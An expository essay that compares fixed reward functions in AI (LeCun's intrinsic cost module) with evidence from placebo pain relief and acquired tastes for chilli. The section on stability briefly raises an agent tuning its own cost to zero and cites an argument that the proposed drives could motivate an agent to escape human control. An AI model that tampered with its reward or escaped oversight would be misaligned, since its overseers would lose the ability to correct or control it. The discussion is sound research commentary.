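# Can people change what feels good or bad? Learned modulation of pain, hunger and pleasure as a test of fixed reward functions

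## The claim that an agent's reward function must not change

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to an agent's present situation, high if it is good for the agent and low if it is bad. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, the agent's whole task is to make the total of these numbers as large as it can over time. Researchers have compared reward to pleasure and pain since the field began. In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto recall starting in 1979 from the idea of a "hedonistic" learning system, one that changes its behavior to get more of a particular signal.

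Animals learn a great deal, but nobody has to teach an infant that burns hurt or that sugar is pleasant. Some artificial agents are designed in a similar way. Most of the agent learns, but its reward function, which determines its basic likes and dislikes, stays as the designer wrote it. The immutable reward assumption is the claim that learning does not change an agent's basic reward function, or that it must not. People provide some apparent counterexamples. They come to enjoy chilli, feel less pain after swallowing a sugar pill, and learn through meditation to sit calmly with sensations that used to distress them. It is hard to establish whether any of these changes alters the reward function itself or whether they all affect only closely related parts of the agent, and answering that question requires distinguishing those parts.

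### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, states this assumption unusually explicitly in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper proposes an agent that learns how the world works and plans with that knowledge. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, a world model predicts the results of an imagined series of actions, and a cost module scores each predicted state. The agent searches for a series with a low total cost, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again.

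LeCun works with costs rather than rewards, which reverses the sign and changes nothing else. The cost module outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort, and it has two parts. The intrinsic cost module computes the discomfort of the moment: high for pain, low or negative for pleasure, and dependent on hunger. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and a nearly empty battery, along with gentler drives such as curiosity and the company of humans. The other part, the trainable critic, predicts what the intrinsic cost module will output later on. In LeCun's notation, with s for the state of the world,

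C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s).

Each ICᵢ is a separate drive, and uᵢ is its weight. The critic, TC, has the same form with its own weights.

The critic keeps learning, but LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost module must be closed both to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not describe how the collapse would happen, but it could happen if the intrinsic cost had adjustable parameters and the agent's learning tuned them, like everything else in the agent, to lower the cost. The easiest solution would be a function that returns zero for every situation. The cost would then stay at zero even as the battery ran flat and the arm overheated, so the agent would have no reason to do anything about either. Engineers know a similar failure. *Learning Abstractions*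 (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the "collapse" of a network that learns to describe its input and to predict that description at the same time. Such a network can make prediction trivial by ignoring the input and always giving the same description.

This argument is sound for a reward function that the agent's own attempts to increase its reward can change. It doesn't apply to a reward function that changes by a separate rule, such as one that slowly adjusts the taste for salt to how much salt the body tends to lose. Evolution could have given animals such rules, and LeCun's sentence excludes them as well as the dangerous kind.

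Although LeCun calls the intrinsic cost immutable, his design allows some adjustment to it. The configurator, an executive module that sets up the others for the task in hand, may change the weights uᵢ. An agent escaping a fire could then temporarily give less weight to its low battery. LeCun wants to keep such adjustments simple because complex modulation could make the agent's basic drives, among which he counts safety guardrails, difficult to control. *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he later gave at Harvard (LeCun, 2024), gives guardrails more prominence, setting "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" beside a task objective that measures the distance to a goal. LeCun thus gives the same protected status to a robot's version of pain and to the rules meant to keep people safe from the robot.

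### Reward, value and prediction error

A little notation makes it possible to say where a learned change takes effect. Let x stand for raw sensation, such as the firing of heat receptors in the skin. An encoder, E, turns it into a description, z = E(x). The reward function, R, takes that description together with the agent's internal state, h, and returns the reward:

r = R(z, h).

The internal state h is the information about the agent's condition that the reward function R takes as input, such as its energy need, salt balance or level of arousal. The configurator's weights belong in h as long as they are temporary settings that the agent can switch back. If pain permanently came to count for less, whatever the agent's condition, it would be more accurate to say that R had changed. Without a limit like this, the assumption that R is fixed becomes unfalsifiable, because any apparent change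 in R can be attributed to h instead.

In LeCun's design, R is the intrinsic cost module with its sign reversed. The module gets its input from perception or the world model, not directly from the world. Both of these learn, so E can change even though R is fixed.

The value function, V, is a learned estimate of the reward still to come: the next reward, plus the one after it at a discount, and so on. Temporal-difference learning trains V from experience. After each step the agent compares what it had expected with what it received plus what it now expects:

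δ = r′ + γV(z′, h′) − V(z, h).

The primes mark the next moment, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and δ is the temporal-difference error. A positive error means things went better than expected. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to V(z, h).

Suppose a child reaches for a hot pan without expecting harm, so that V is 0, and receives a reward of −10 on contact. If nothing further follows, the error δ is −10. With a learning fraction of one half, V for reaching falls to −5. The next time, the error is −5 and V falls to −7.5, and the time after that the error is −2.5. The reward r is −10 every time, but an observer who could measure only δ would see the burn's effect halve with each repetition and might conclude that the child was getting used to pain. Researchers could make this mistake when they record brain activity, because many brain signals that respond to reward behave more like δ than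 like r.

In LeCun's simplest recipe for training the critic, the agent's memory stores past states together with their intrinsic costs. The critic learns to predict, from an earlier state, the cost that followed some time later, by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual cost. In both schemes, reward trains the value function, but the value function has no means of changing the reward function. LeCun applies the same division to human emotion, attributing pain, pleasure and hunger to brain structures like the intrinsic cost module, and fear and elation to structures like the critic. On this view, a person can learn to fear dogs or look forward to Fridays without any change in the reward function.

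### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims are easily confused: that human reward is fixed, that an artificial agent's reward ought to be fixed, and that fixing it keeps behaviour stable. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The idea that human reward is fixed is a biological hypothesis, and LeCun only hints at it. He compares the intrinsic cost module to the amygdala and other brain structures involved in reward, but calls the parallels somewhat speculative. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on the same design, gives a more definite division of labour, in which the hard-wired module models basic needs like pain, pleasure and hunger, while culture, norms and other people act through changes in the critic. Applied to people, this predicts that upbringing and company should change what someone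 expects and pursues, but not how bad a burn feels or how nasty a bitter drink tastes in the moment.

More recently, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that the objective functions of organisms "are not fixed". Their examples do not support this apparent retraction. They cite periods in early life when the brain is especially ready to learn certain things, the consolidation of memories during sleep, switches between exploring and sticking with a known good option, and children's preference for learning from people they trust. These change when, what and how strongly an organism learns, but none is a case of the same burn, in the same bodily condition, becoming less bad. The design they propose also keeps a hard-wired controller that decides when the agent should explore, plan or act, and whose inputs include pain detectors and energy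 levels.

Whether an artificial agent's reward function should be fixed is a design question that facts about people cannot settle. The rule that it must not change may appeal partly because of a convention in reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes on the field's mathematical framework, places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is a sensible way to pose a problem, but a brain need not have the same boundary. The convention also rules out only arbitrary changes, so it could still allow some kinds of learning to change reward.

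The claim about stability is the one a safety engineer needs, and it has the least support. Sealing R leaves the encoder, the value function, the world model and the agent's habits free to change. LeCun's agent also has a reactive mode, in which a trained policy maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the cost. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animals pursue internally generated signals that can become mismatched to their surroundings, leading to problems such as addiction and self-harm, and that artificial agents built on similar signals may be vulnerable in the same way. On this account, behaviour can go badly wrong even if the reward function never changes. Choosing what to seal is a separate difficulty. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the drives LeCun suggests could give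 an agent motives to escape human control.

A person who became addicted while their reward function stayed the same would be evidence against stability, but would not refute the biological hypothesis. A person whose reward function changed, and who went on living much as before, would refute it. Such a case would also give us less reason to fear collapse, though an artificial agent might lack whatever limits the change in people.

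### One burn and five explanations

Suppose a cook touches the rim of a hot pan in January and rates the pain at 7 out of 10. In June the cook touches the same pan at the same temperature for the same length of time, and rates the pain at 4. The cook's skin is no thicker and the nerves are undamaged. The rating fell because of something the cook learned in between, and that learning could have acted in any of five places.

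Learning could have changed the input to the reward function. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and transmission of signals of actual or threatened tissue damage, and the brain can damp it through fibres that run down to the spinal cord. If the cook has come to expect relief from a particular ointment, that expectation may trigger this damping, so a weaker signal reaches the reward function. A change in how the brain encodes the signal would also be an input change, as long as it came before the reward function.

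Alternatively, the cook's internal state may differ. Months of busy evenings may have made kitchen noise a cue for bodily arousal, and the reward function may always have assigned a smaller penalty to a burn when arousal is high. In that case, the cook learned the link between noise and arousal, but the rule that converts a burn and a level of arousal into a degree of badness has not changed. The same pan touched on a quiet morning would hurt as much as it did in January.

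In a mapping change, the description of the burn (z) and the internal state (h) are the same as in January, but R has a different value for them, so the burn is now less bad in itself.

Another explanation is that the cook's predictions have changed while the momentary badness of the burn has stayed the same. In January the cook did not know whether the burn would blister or mean a week off work. By June the cook has learned from experience that such burns fade within the hour. The value function has changed, so the contact no longer causes alarm. Since people seldom separate a pain from their dread of what comes next, the cook may sincerely say that the burn hurts less.

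Finally, only the cook's report of the pain may have changed. The other cooks might make fun of anyone who complains, or the cook may have spilled boiling oil in March and since then saved the top of the scale for pain worse than a hot pan causes. In either case, the rating would fall from 7 to 4 without any change in the signals behind it.

The cases differ in what would restore the January pain, and this difference is also a rough guide to testing them.

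| Kind of change | What differs in June | What would bring the January pain back |
|---|---|---|
| Input change | z, the description of the burn | Delivering the January signal to the reward function |
| State change | h, the internal state | Returning the body to its January condition |
| Mapping change | R, the reward function | Neither of these; only a further change in R |
| Prediction change | V, the expectation of what follows | The momentary pain never fell; uncertainty would revive the dread |
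| Report change | The rating | The pain never fell; a different way of asking might reveal it |

Only a mapping change refutes the strict assumption. The other four are compatible with a reward function that nothing in the cook's life has changed, even if they greatly affect the cook's comfort.

Ratings cannot isolate a mapping change, because an outsider controls x and at best learns something about r, and different pairs of E and R can produce the same composite R(E(x), h). Suppose the encoder outputs a number for the strength of the burn, and the reward is minus that number. Halving the encoder's output then has the same effect on r as halving the reward function's response to it. Telling the two apart requires evidence about z itself, and some may come from other parts of the brain that use z. If the encoder has reduced all its outputs, the cook may also have become worse at judging which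 of two pans is hotter, whereas a change in R alone should leave that skill intact. This test is imperfect, because the brain may well carry the intensity of a pain and its unpleasantness along partly separate routes.

### Tools for telling the changes apart

For pain, two brain-scan patterns help distinguish between the explanations. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen at many thousands of points in the brain. For each pattern, researchers multiply these readings by weights fixed in advance and add the results to get a person's score. The weights of the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) come from a study that applied heat of different strengths to volunteers' skin and fitted the weights to their pain ratings. The score tracks the strength of nociceptive input. A lower score in June would suggest that less nociceptive signal is reaching the cook's brain, which favours an input change.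 A steady score would make an input change less likely, but would not distinguish between the other explanations. The NPS may also partly reflect r as well as z, because stronger heat in the original scans both sent a stronger signal and hurt more.

The Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) is a pattern of brain activity that predicts differences in pain ratings left unexplained by stimulus strength and the NPS. Some of this activity is in regions associated with motivation and evaluation, such as the nucleus accumbens. If the cook's SIIPS score had fallen while the NPS score stayed steady, it would be hard to argue that only the cook's outward behavior had changed. But a researcher could not tell from the score whether R, V or h was responsible. Because the SIIPS, like the NPS, was trained to predict ratings, part of the pattern may also reflect judging a pain and choosing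 a number for it.

The naloxone test uses a drug in place of a scanner. Naloxone blocks opioid receptors, on which both morphine and the body's own opioids act. The experimenter gives some participants naloxone and others salt water, without telling them which, and compares how much of the learned relief remains. If naloxone abolishes the relief, the effect depends on the body's opioids and is unlikely to be just a change in how people use the rating scale. Some participants who have learned no relief must also receive naloxone, since the drug might increase pain by itself. The test doesn't show where the opioids act. They weaken the incoming signal in the spinal cord, and they also act in brain regions that affect how pleasant or unpleasant a thing is, so a positive result fits an input change and a mapping change equally well. If naloxone leaves the relief intact, the relief could still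 depend on some other chemical system.

Researchers can measure reactions to taste from facial movements, without relying on verbal reports. Rats and human newborns lick their lips or put out their tongues at something sweet and gape at something bitter, and an observer can count these movements on video. The counts serve as a measure of liking, the immediate hedonic response to a thing, as opposed to wanting, the motivational pull towards it. A person can crave a cigarette, for example, and not enjoy it. But the movements can change even if the reward function does not. A rat that stops gaping at a strong salt solution may be short of salt, which is a state change, or may taste the solution more faintly. Rats still make these movements after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the forebrain, so the movements do not prove that the animal feels pleasure or disgust. Adult humans can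 also suppress them.

Outcome devaluation tests how an animal predicts the value of an outcome. An animal first learns to press a lever for a certain food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by feeding the animal its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Afterwards the animal can press the lever again, but no food is delivered. If it presses less from the start, it is using what it now knows about the food. If it presses as before, a stored habit or an out-of-date value estimate is driving it, and its behaviour is a poor guide to how good the food would now be. The test does not show why the food lost its appeal. Feeding the animal its fill changes its internal state, while pairing the food with illness might change the reward that the taste produces, or only make the animal expect to be sick.

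None of these methods measures R, and a convincing case for a mapping change has to combine several of them. The signal reaching the brain would have to be the same as before, and the person would still have to be able to tell stronger stimuli from weaker ones. The change would have to persist after the researcher returned the body to its earlier condition. It would also have to appear in an immediate, nonverbal response, when the person has no reason to expect anything different to follow the stimulus.

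## Placebo pain relief

Placebo analgesia is pain relief that comes from expecting a treatment to work, such as the relief the cook might have got from expecting an ointment to help. It follows a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, a plain skin cream or an injection of salt water. Experimenters can produce it quite reliably, but they disagree about where in the nervous system it arises. A weaker signal from the spinal cord would be an input change, but if the signal arrives at full strength and the person minds it less, a mapping change is possible.

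### Teaching someone to expect relief

Experimenters teach people to expect relief from an inert treatment in two ways, often together. They tell people that the treatment works (suggestion), or they pair it with real relief so that people feel it work (conditioning).

Necka, Akintola and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, used both verbal suggestion and conditioning on 40 healthy volunteers. A nurse practitioner showed each volunteer a cream with a pharmacy label, described it as a strong painkiller similar to lidocaine, and applied it to three patches of skin on the forearm. A research assistant put the same inert cream on three other patches and called it skin lotion. The volunteers then took part in what they thought was a check that the medicine was working. They expected the same heat on both kinds of patch, enough to cause pain of about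 7 out of 10, but the experimenters secretly lowered the heat on the "painkiller" patch to a level that usually rated a 3. After four trials on each patch, the volunteers expected more relief from the cream than they had after the verbal suggestion alone. The experimenters then tested the cream's placebo effect on fresh patches, with equal heat under both creams.

Conditioning can also use a real drug. A patient who has had painkiller injections for several days may feel some relief from an injection of salt water. In both versions, the treatment becomes a cue, and the person learns to predict less pain when the cue is present. It is less clear whether this prediction also changes the pain.

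*Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) pooled individual results from 16 brain-imaging studies with 409 participants to estimate how much conditioning adds to suggestion. Relief averaged 9.2 points on a 100-point scale in the five studies that used suggestion alone and 12.2 points in the 11 that added conditioning. The gap shrank to 1.34 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.9) once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, how much pain people felt without the placebo, and other differences between studies, so conditioning may have added nothing to the average. Relief was more uniform in the studies with conditioning, where the variance left unexplained after the adjustments was 155, compared with 393 in the studies without it.

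Spisak and colleagues explain these results by treating perception as a kind of inference, in which the brain combines the incoming signal with what it already expects and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the signal from the skin indicates a burn of strength 7, and the cream leads the person to expect a 3. If the signal is four times as reliable as the expectation, the combined estimate is (4 × 7 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 6.2. If first-hand experience of relief makes the expectation as reliable as the signal, the estimate falls to 5, even though the signal is still 7.

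On this account, a placebo could cause an input change in the encoder even if the spinal cord transmits the same signal as before. Evidence that a placebo acts in the brain therefore does not by itself show that it acts on the reward function.

### The pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord

Nerve fibres from the skin end in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where they pass their signal to neurons that carry it to the brain. The brain can weaken the signal at this relay. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, including the rostral part of the anterior cingulate cortex, excite the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. The periaqueductal gray acts on the rostral ventromedial medulla, lower in the brainstem, whose fibres run down to the dorsal horn and inhibit the relay. Opioid receptors are present at every stage, so both morphine and the body's own opioids can activate this descending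 control.

*The Mechanism of Placebo Analgesia* (Levine, Gordon and Fields, 1978) provided early evidence that placebos relieve pain through the body's own opioids. A few hours after having impacted wisdom teeth removed, patients received either a placebo or naloxone, and neither they nor the staff knew which. Patients reported more pain after naloxone than after the placebo. The researchers also divided the patients who received the placebo first into responders, whose pain had stayed level or fallen, and non-responders, whose pain had grown. A later dose of naloxone raised the responders' pain to the level of the non-responders' but had no such effect on the non-responders. This pattern would be expected if the body's opioids had relieved the responders' pain and naloxone blocked that relief. But every group received an injection, so the study could not show how the responders' pain would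 have developed untreated.

Later imaging studies traced the effect to the descending pathway. Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* that placebos and opioid drugs change activity in many of the same brain regions, including the prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex, the periaqueductal gray and the medulla, and that naloxone reverses the change. They also describe a second route, in which relief from conditioning without conscious expectation seems to depend on the body's own cannabinoids and on a pathway that starts in the amygdala. The naloxone test would not detect this kind of relief.

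In *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia* (2009), Eippert, Finsterbusch, Bingel and Büchel scanned the spinal cords of a small group of volunteers while applying painful heat to skin treated with either a supposed painkiller or a control cream. The heat produced less spinal cord activity with the supposed painkiller. The spinal relay comes before any part of the brain that could judge how bad a pain is, so this is the most direct human evidence that a placebo can cause an input change. But the spinal cord is hard to scan because it is thin and moves with every breath and heartbeat, and the sample was too small to show how much of the usual relief comes from the input change.

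### Switching the relief off in animals

Brain scans show which regions are active during placebo relief, but usually not whether the relief depends on them. In animals, researchers can test this by switching particular neurons on or off.

Neyama and colleagues studied rats with a nerve injury in one hind leg that made the paw abnormally sensitive. They measured how much pressure each rat tolerated before pulling the paw away. Once a day for four days they injected gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and an hour later the rats tolerated more pressure. The effect wore off completely within 24 hours. On the fifth day they injected salt water instead, and the rats again tolerated more pressure. An earlier team had failed to condition pain relief in rats with nerve injuries. Neyama and colleagues attribute that failure to the team's complicated cue, which mixed sights, smells and textures, and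 they used the injection alone as theirs.

They had also genetically altered the rats so that a second drug would activate only those prefrontal neurons that carry the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. Activating these neurons on the fifth day eliminated the relief, and silencing the neurons that run from the prefrontal cortex to the periaqueductal gray reduced it. Recordings from brain slices showed that most of the receptor-carrying neurons are inhibitory and hold back the output to the periaqueductal gray, which explains why activating them had a similar effect to silencing the output neurons. The body's opioids quieten the inhibitory neurons, which lets the output through and starts the descending control.

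Activating the receptor-carrying neurons might have masked the relief by causing extra pain. Activation did make the paw more sensitive in uninjured rats. It did not do so in injured rats that had not learned to expect relief, which is evidence against this explanation, but those rats were already so sensitive that a further increase might have been hard to detect.

Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, taught mice to expect relief without using a drug. The mice started each session on a painfully hot floor (48 °C) and could escape to a second chamber with a 30 °C floor. After three days, the researchers heated both floors to 48 °C. Trained mice that crossed into the second chamber took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up and jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds, roughly the time it took them to discover that the second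 floor was hot too.

Naloxone given on the day of the test abolished the relief but did not detectably change how long the mice stayed in the second chamber or how soon they went back to the first. The mice seem to have still expected the second chamber to be better, even though their pain behaviour had returned to normal. If the relief had consisted only of this expectation, naloxone should have removed both. But with ten mice in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect on the preference for the second chamber.

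Chen and colleagues then recorded from neurons that run from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay station on the way to the cerebellum that had no established role in pain. These neurons became more active at the moment of crossing as training went on, but did not respond to painful heat or pressure. In brain slices from trained mice, the connections onto these neurons were stronger, and brief bursts of stimulation increased the current through these connections for at least 40 minutes. In slices from untrained mice, the increase soon faded. Silencing the pathway with light during the test made trained mice react to the heat sooner. Activating it in untrained mice made them slower to withdraw their paws from a hot plate and less sensitive to pressure.

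The strengthened connections belong to neurons that signal expected relief. They resemble a learned prediction, and nothing in the recordings suggests that training changed a rule for how bad heat is. How the prediction reduces pain is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose that the cerebellum acts on the periaqueductal gray, but did not test this. Neither animal study measured the signal leaving the spinal cord. The evidence for a change in the input comes from the known anatomy and the paw-withdrawal tests, because pulling a paw away from pressure is largely a spinal reflex. Licking and jumping depend more on the brain, so they could change even if the input did not.

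### What the largest human studies found

If descending control causes most placebo relief in people, the NPS, which gauges the incoming signal, should fall along with pain ratings. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 603 people in 20 studies and found that the NPS hardly fell. Placebos reduced pain ratings by d = 0.66 but the NPS by only d = 0.08, where d is the average difference between two conditions divided by the spread of individual scores.

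The NPS could miss changes in particular regions. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) searched the whole brain in the same 603 people and found reduced activity in the insula, the cerebellum and an area near the habenula, a small structure involved in responses to unpleasant events. All the reductions were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Participants who reported more relief showed larger reductions in the insula and in parts of the thalamus that receive the pain signal from the spinal cord. Zunhammer and colleagues concluded that weaker nociception is part of placebo relief but unlikely to be all of it.

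Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then carried out a much larger single experiment, with 392 participants. They gave each person two identical creams and described one as an effective painkiller called Prodicaine. Participants saw fake ratings suggesting that the cream had helped earlier volunteers, then felt heat that the experimenters had secretly reduced on the skin treated with Prodicaine. In the scanner, the heat was the same under both creams, but pain ratings were about 30% lower with Prodicaine (d = 0.53). Ratings were also lower for painful pressure (d = 0.34), which had not been used in the training.

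The NPS rose when the heat or pressure did, so the measure was working, but the placebo did not reduce it. The effect for heat was d = 0.04, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure.

A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that weaker input explains less than half of the average relief, and probably much less. In the standardised units of the analysis, raising the heat by one degree raised pain ratings by 0.409 and the NPS by 0.245. Prodicaine lowered the ratings by 0.359, as much as cooling the skin by 0.88 of a degree would. If weaker input had caused all of that relief, the NPS should have fallen by about 0.22 (0.88 × 0.245). It fell by 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to a fall of 0.10. The calculation assumes that the NPS responds to descending control in the same way as it does to cooler skin.

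The SIIPS, which reflects influences on pain beyond the incoming signal, did fall, by d = 0.19 for heat and d = 0.15 for pressure. Activity also rose in some prefrontal areas that help assess value and regulate emotion. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues take this to mean that placebo relief comes mostly from how the brain evaluates pain. But the SIIPS fell much less than the ratings did, so the scans account for only part of the relief people reported.

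During painful pressure, the placebo increased activity in several regions that receive pain signals, including the thalamus and the posterior insula. The researchers suggest that these regions may be responding to prediction error, since someone who expects little pain and then feels the full pressure gets a larger unpleasant surprise. They also suggest that fear of pain normally triggers some descending control, which a reassuring cream would remove. Both explanations are speculative, but neither fits the idea that the placebo weakened the incoming signal.

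A minority of people could have strong descending control that does not show in the average. In the same experiment, people who reported more relief tended to show a larger fall in the NPS. But the two creams were on different patches of skin, and the researchers could not rule out that some people's Prodicaine patch was less sensitive. That would have lowered both their pain rating and their NPS without any placebo effect.

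### Training, species and type of pain

Conditioning could explain the conflict. Spisak and colleagues note that the evidence for opioid release and spinal cord changes comes only from studies that used it. In their own analysis, activity in the primary touch cortex and the middle and posterior insula fell significantly only in studies that combined conditioning with suggestion. Relief also correlated more strongly with the NPS in those studies (−0.19) than in studies that used suggestion alone (−0.10). But a correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in relief between people, and the evidence that the two correlations differ is weak.

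Conditioning alone cannot be the explanation, because Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also used it and found no change in the NPS. The amount and kind of conditioning might matter more. Their participants felt reduced heat during a single short procedure, while the rats received a painkiller for four days and the mice had three days of real escape. No large imaging study has yet given people a painkiller for several days and then tested them with a placebo.

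Species may differ, but such a difference is hard to separate from a difference in methods. Researchers can't tell a rat that a cream works, so animals always learn from experience. Researchers also judge an animal's pain by its movements and a person's by a numerical rating, and a change in the spinal cord would affect a reflex more directly than a rating. The naloxone results in humans and the scans by Eippert and colleagues suggest that people have a similar system, but they may not use it much in a typical experiment.

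The type of pain does not fully explain the studies' different results either. Neyama and colleagues studied mice with a lasting nerve injury, but the mice in the other experiment were healthy and felt brief heat, much like human volunteers, and their relief still depended on opioids. In people, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found no fall in the NPS for either heat or pressure. The strength of the pain may matter more. Most pain ratings in the Botvinik-Nezer study were below "moderate", whereas the dental patients had just had surgery. Descending control might become active mainly when pain is severe or prolonged. Large laboratory studies would then tend to miss it, because the pain they use has to be tolerable for hundreds of volunteers.

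The NPS does respond to expectation, so insensitivity to expectation does not explain the null result. Necka and colleagues also taught their volunteers that one sound, such as a door chime, meant mild heat was coming and another meant strong heat. When moderate heat followed, the sounds changed the ratings and the NPS. The placebo cream did not change the NPS, and its effect on the ratings varied so much between people that it gave no consistent relief. Learned information can therefore alter how the brain responds to an incoming signal, but a belief about a treatment may do so less readily than a specific warning about the next stimulus.

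### Placebos given openly, and the objection that only the ratings change

Participants in these experiments know what the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who has just watched a nurse apply a painkiller may give a lower pain rating out of politeness, or because a high one would seem foolish. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reply that their participants were under no extra pressure, because the effect on ratings was about as large as in earlier studies. This is a weak defence, since the earlier studies put people under the same kind of pressure. The fall in the SIIPS is better evidence but not decisive, since that pattern may partly reflect how people choose a rating.

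The other evidence makes it hard to believe that placebos change only what people report. Naloxone raised pain in patients who did not know they had received it, and it should not affect how politely they answer. The spinal cord responded less under placebo in the study by Eippert and colleagues, and placebo relief also appears in mice and rats, which give no ratings. Even so, the ratings may not be accurate. Placebos could reduce pain modestly while people also understate their pain considerably out of politeness, which would help explain why ratings in the large human studies fall so much further than any brain measure.

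In *Open-Label Placebo Treatment in Chronic Low Back Pain* (2016), Carvalho and colleagues gave patients pills openly described as placebos alongside their usual treatment for three weeks. These patients reported a greater reduction in pain than those who received usual treatment alone. Although the patients were not deceived, suggestion could still have influenced them, because the researchers told them that placebos can have powerful effects. Patients also knew which group they were in, so those without pills may have rated their pain higher out of disappointment.

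A laboratory study by Schafer and colleagues (2015) further reduced the role of suggestion. According to Spisak and colleagues, several days of conditioning produced relief that persisted after participants learned the treatment was a placebo and stopped expecting it to work. Something other than conscious belief must have sustained the relief. The kind of value function described earlier would behave like this, because it learns from past outcomes and does not update when someone explains that the treatment is a placebo. A conditioned trigger for descending control would also outlast the belief. Either explanation would be hard to reconcile with the view that people merely say what they think they should, although participants might still have been trying to be consistent with their earlier ratings.

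### Which kind of change the evidence favours

None of these results requires a mapping change, and several count against a general one. Within a single session, a volunteer rates the same heat lower on one patch of skin than on another. The trained mice still showed the relief inside the apparatus a week after training, but outside it they were as sensitive as untrained mice to heat, pressure and an irritant injection. If learning had made burns less bad in themselves, the change should have appeared in other places too.

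The reward function might have learned only that a burn under this particular cream is less bad. Placebo experiments are poorly suited to testing this. The heat would have to feel just as strong but less unpleasant, and participants in the study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues barely distinguished between the two. Their ratings of strength and unpleasantness had a typical correlation of 0.96. A placebo is also meant to change what people expect, so a researcher cannot hold expectation constant and still have a placebo effect to study.

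A state change could contribute if trusting the cream makes people calmer and being calm makes pain less unpleasant. These experiments did not separate the effect of calmness from the effect of the cream.

An input change has the strongest support overall, because researchers have removed placebo relief by blocking opioid receptors and by interfering with the neurons that start descending control. But in healthy volunteers after a brief training session, a weaker signal from the spinal cord probably explains only a small part of the relief. The rest could be a later input change, in which the brain's estimate of the burn moves towards what the person expected, or a prediction change, in which the person worries less about what will follow. Some of it is probably a change in report.

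## Acquired tastes for chilli, bitterness and new flavours

Placebo relief usually depends on a particular cream or place, and it only makes a bad sensation less bad. By contrast, many people who disliked their first coffee or chilli pepper later enjoy it wherever they are, and continue to for decades. A weaker signal from the mouth could explain why they stopped minding the burn, but not why they want more of it. Acquired tastes are therefore a more promising place to look for a mapping change, but they are harder to interpret, because people also eat and drink for nourishment, caffeine and company, and may seek out something whose taste they still dislike.

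### What newborns like and dislike

Ganchrow, Steiner and Daher (1983), in *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities*, gave 23 newborns water, sugar solutions and two bitter liquids, and filmed their faces. The people who scored the films did not know which liquid each baby had tasted. Some movements appeared with every liquid, but others were linked to a particular taste and became more common as the solution got stronger. According to the review *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a sugar solution of the strength used in such tests also eases a baby's pain during injections, probably through the body's own opioids.

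*Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that infants are neutral or mildly positive about salty and sour tastes but clearly dislike bitter ones. Infants' liking for sweetness and dislike of bitterness make evolutionary sense, since sweet foods are usually good sources of energy and many bitter plants are poisonous. Both reactions appear before a child has had much chance to learn about food, so they are about as close as researchers can get to the reward function a person starts with.

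The burn of chilli, which is not a taste, comes from capsaicin, a chemical that activates a receptor called TRPV1 on sensory nerve endings in the mouth and throughout the body (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022, *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*). The same receptor responds to heat, so chilli sets off some of the same nerves as scalding soup, though in ordinary amounts it does not injure the mouth as the soup does.

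### How a dislike can become a liking

Repeated exposure may be enough to make people like chilli. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed, observed and tested people in a Mexican village and in the United States. The villagers gave young children a little chilli and gradually increased the amount, and the children came to like it more between about two and nine years old. In an experiment that Siebert and colleagues review, 12 adults ate a spicy meal once a week and found it more pleasant in the fifth week than in the first, though their ratings went up and down in between.

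Exposure to chilli usually comes with social influence. Rozin told the radio station KAZU (2015) that whether people like chilli probably depends on how much others have pressed or taught them to eat it. In the 1980 study, 46% of the Americans who liked chilli said their parents had introduced them to it early, compared with 6% of those who did not like it. Parents also pass on genes, and a Finnish twin study attributed between 18% and 58% of the variation in liking for pungent food to genetic differences, depending on the measure. Social pressure could also change what people report without changing what they feel, if teenagers who want to look tough claim to enjoy a burn that they merely tolerate.

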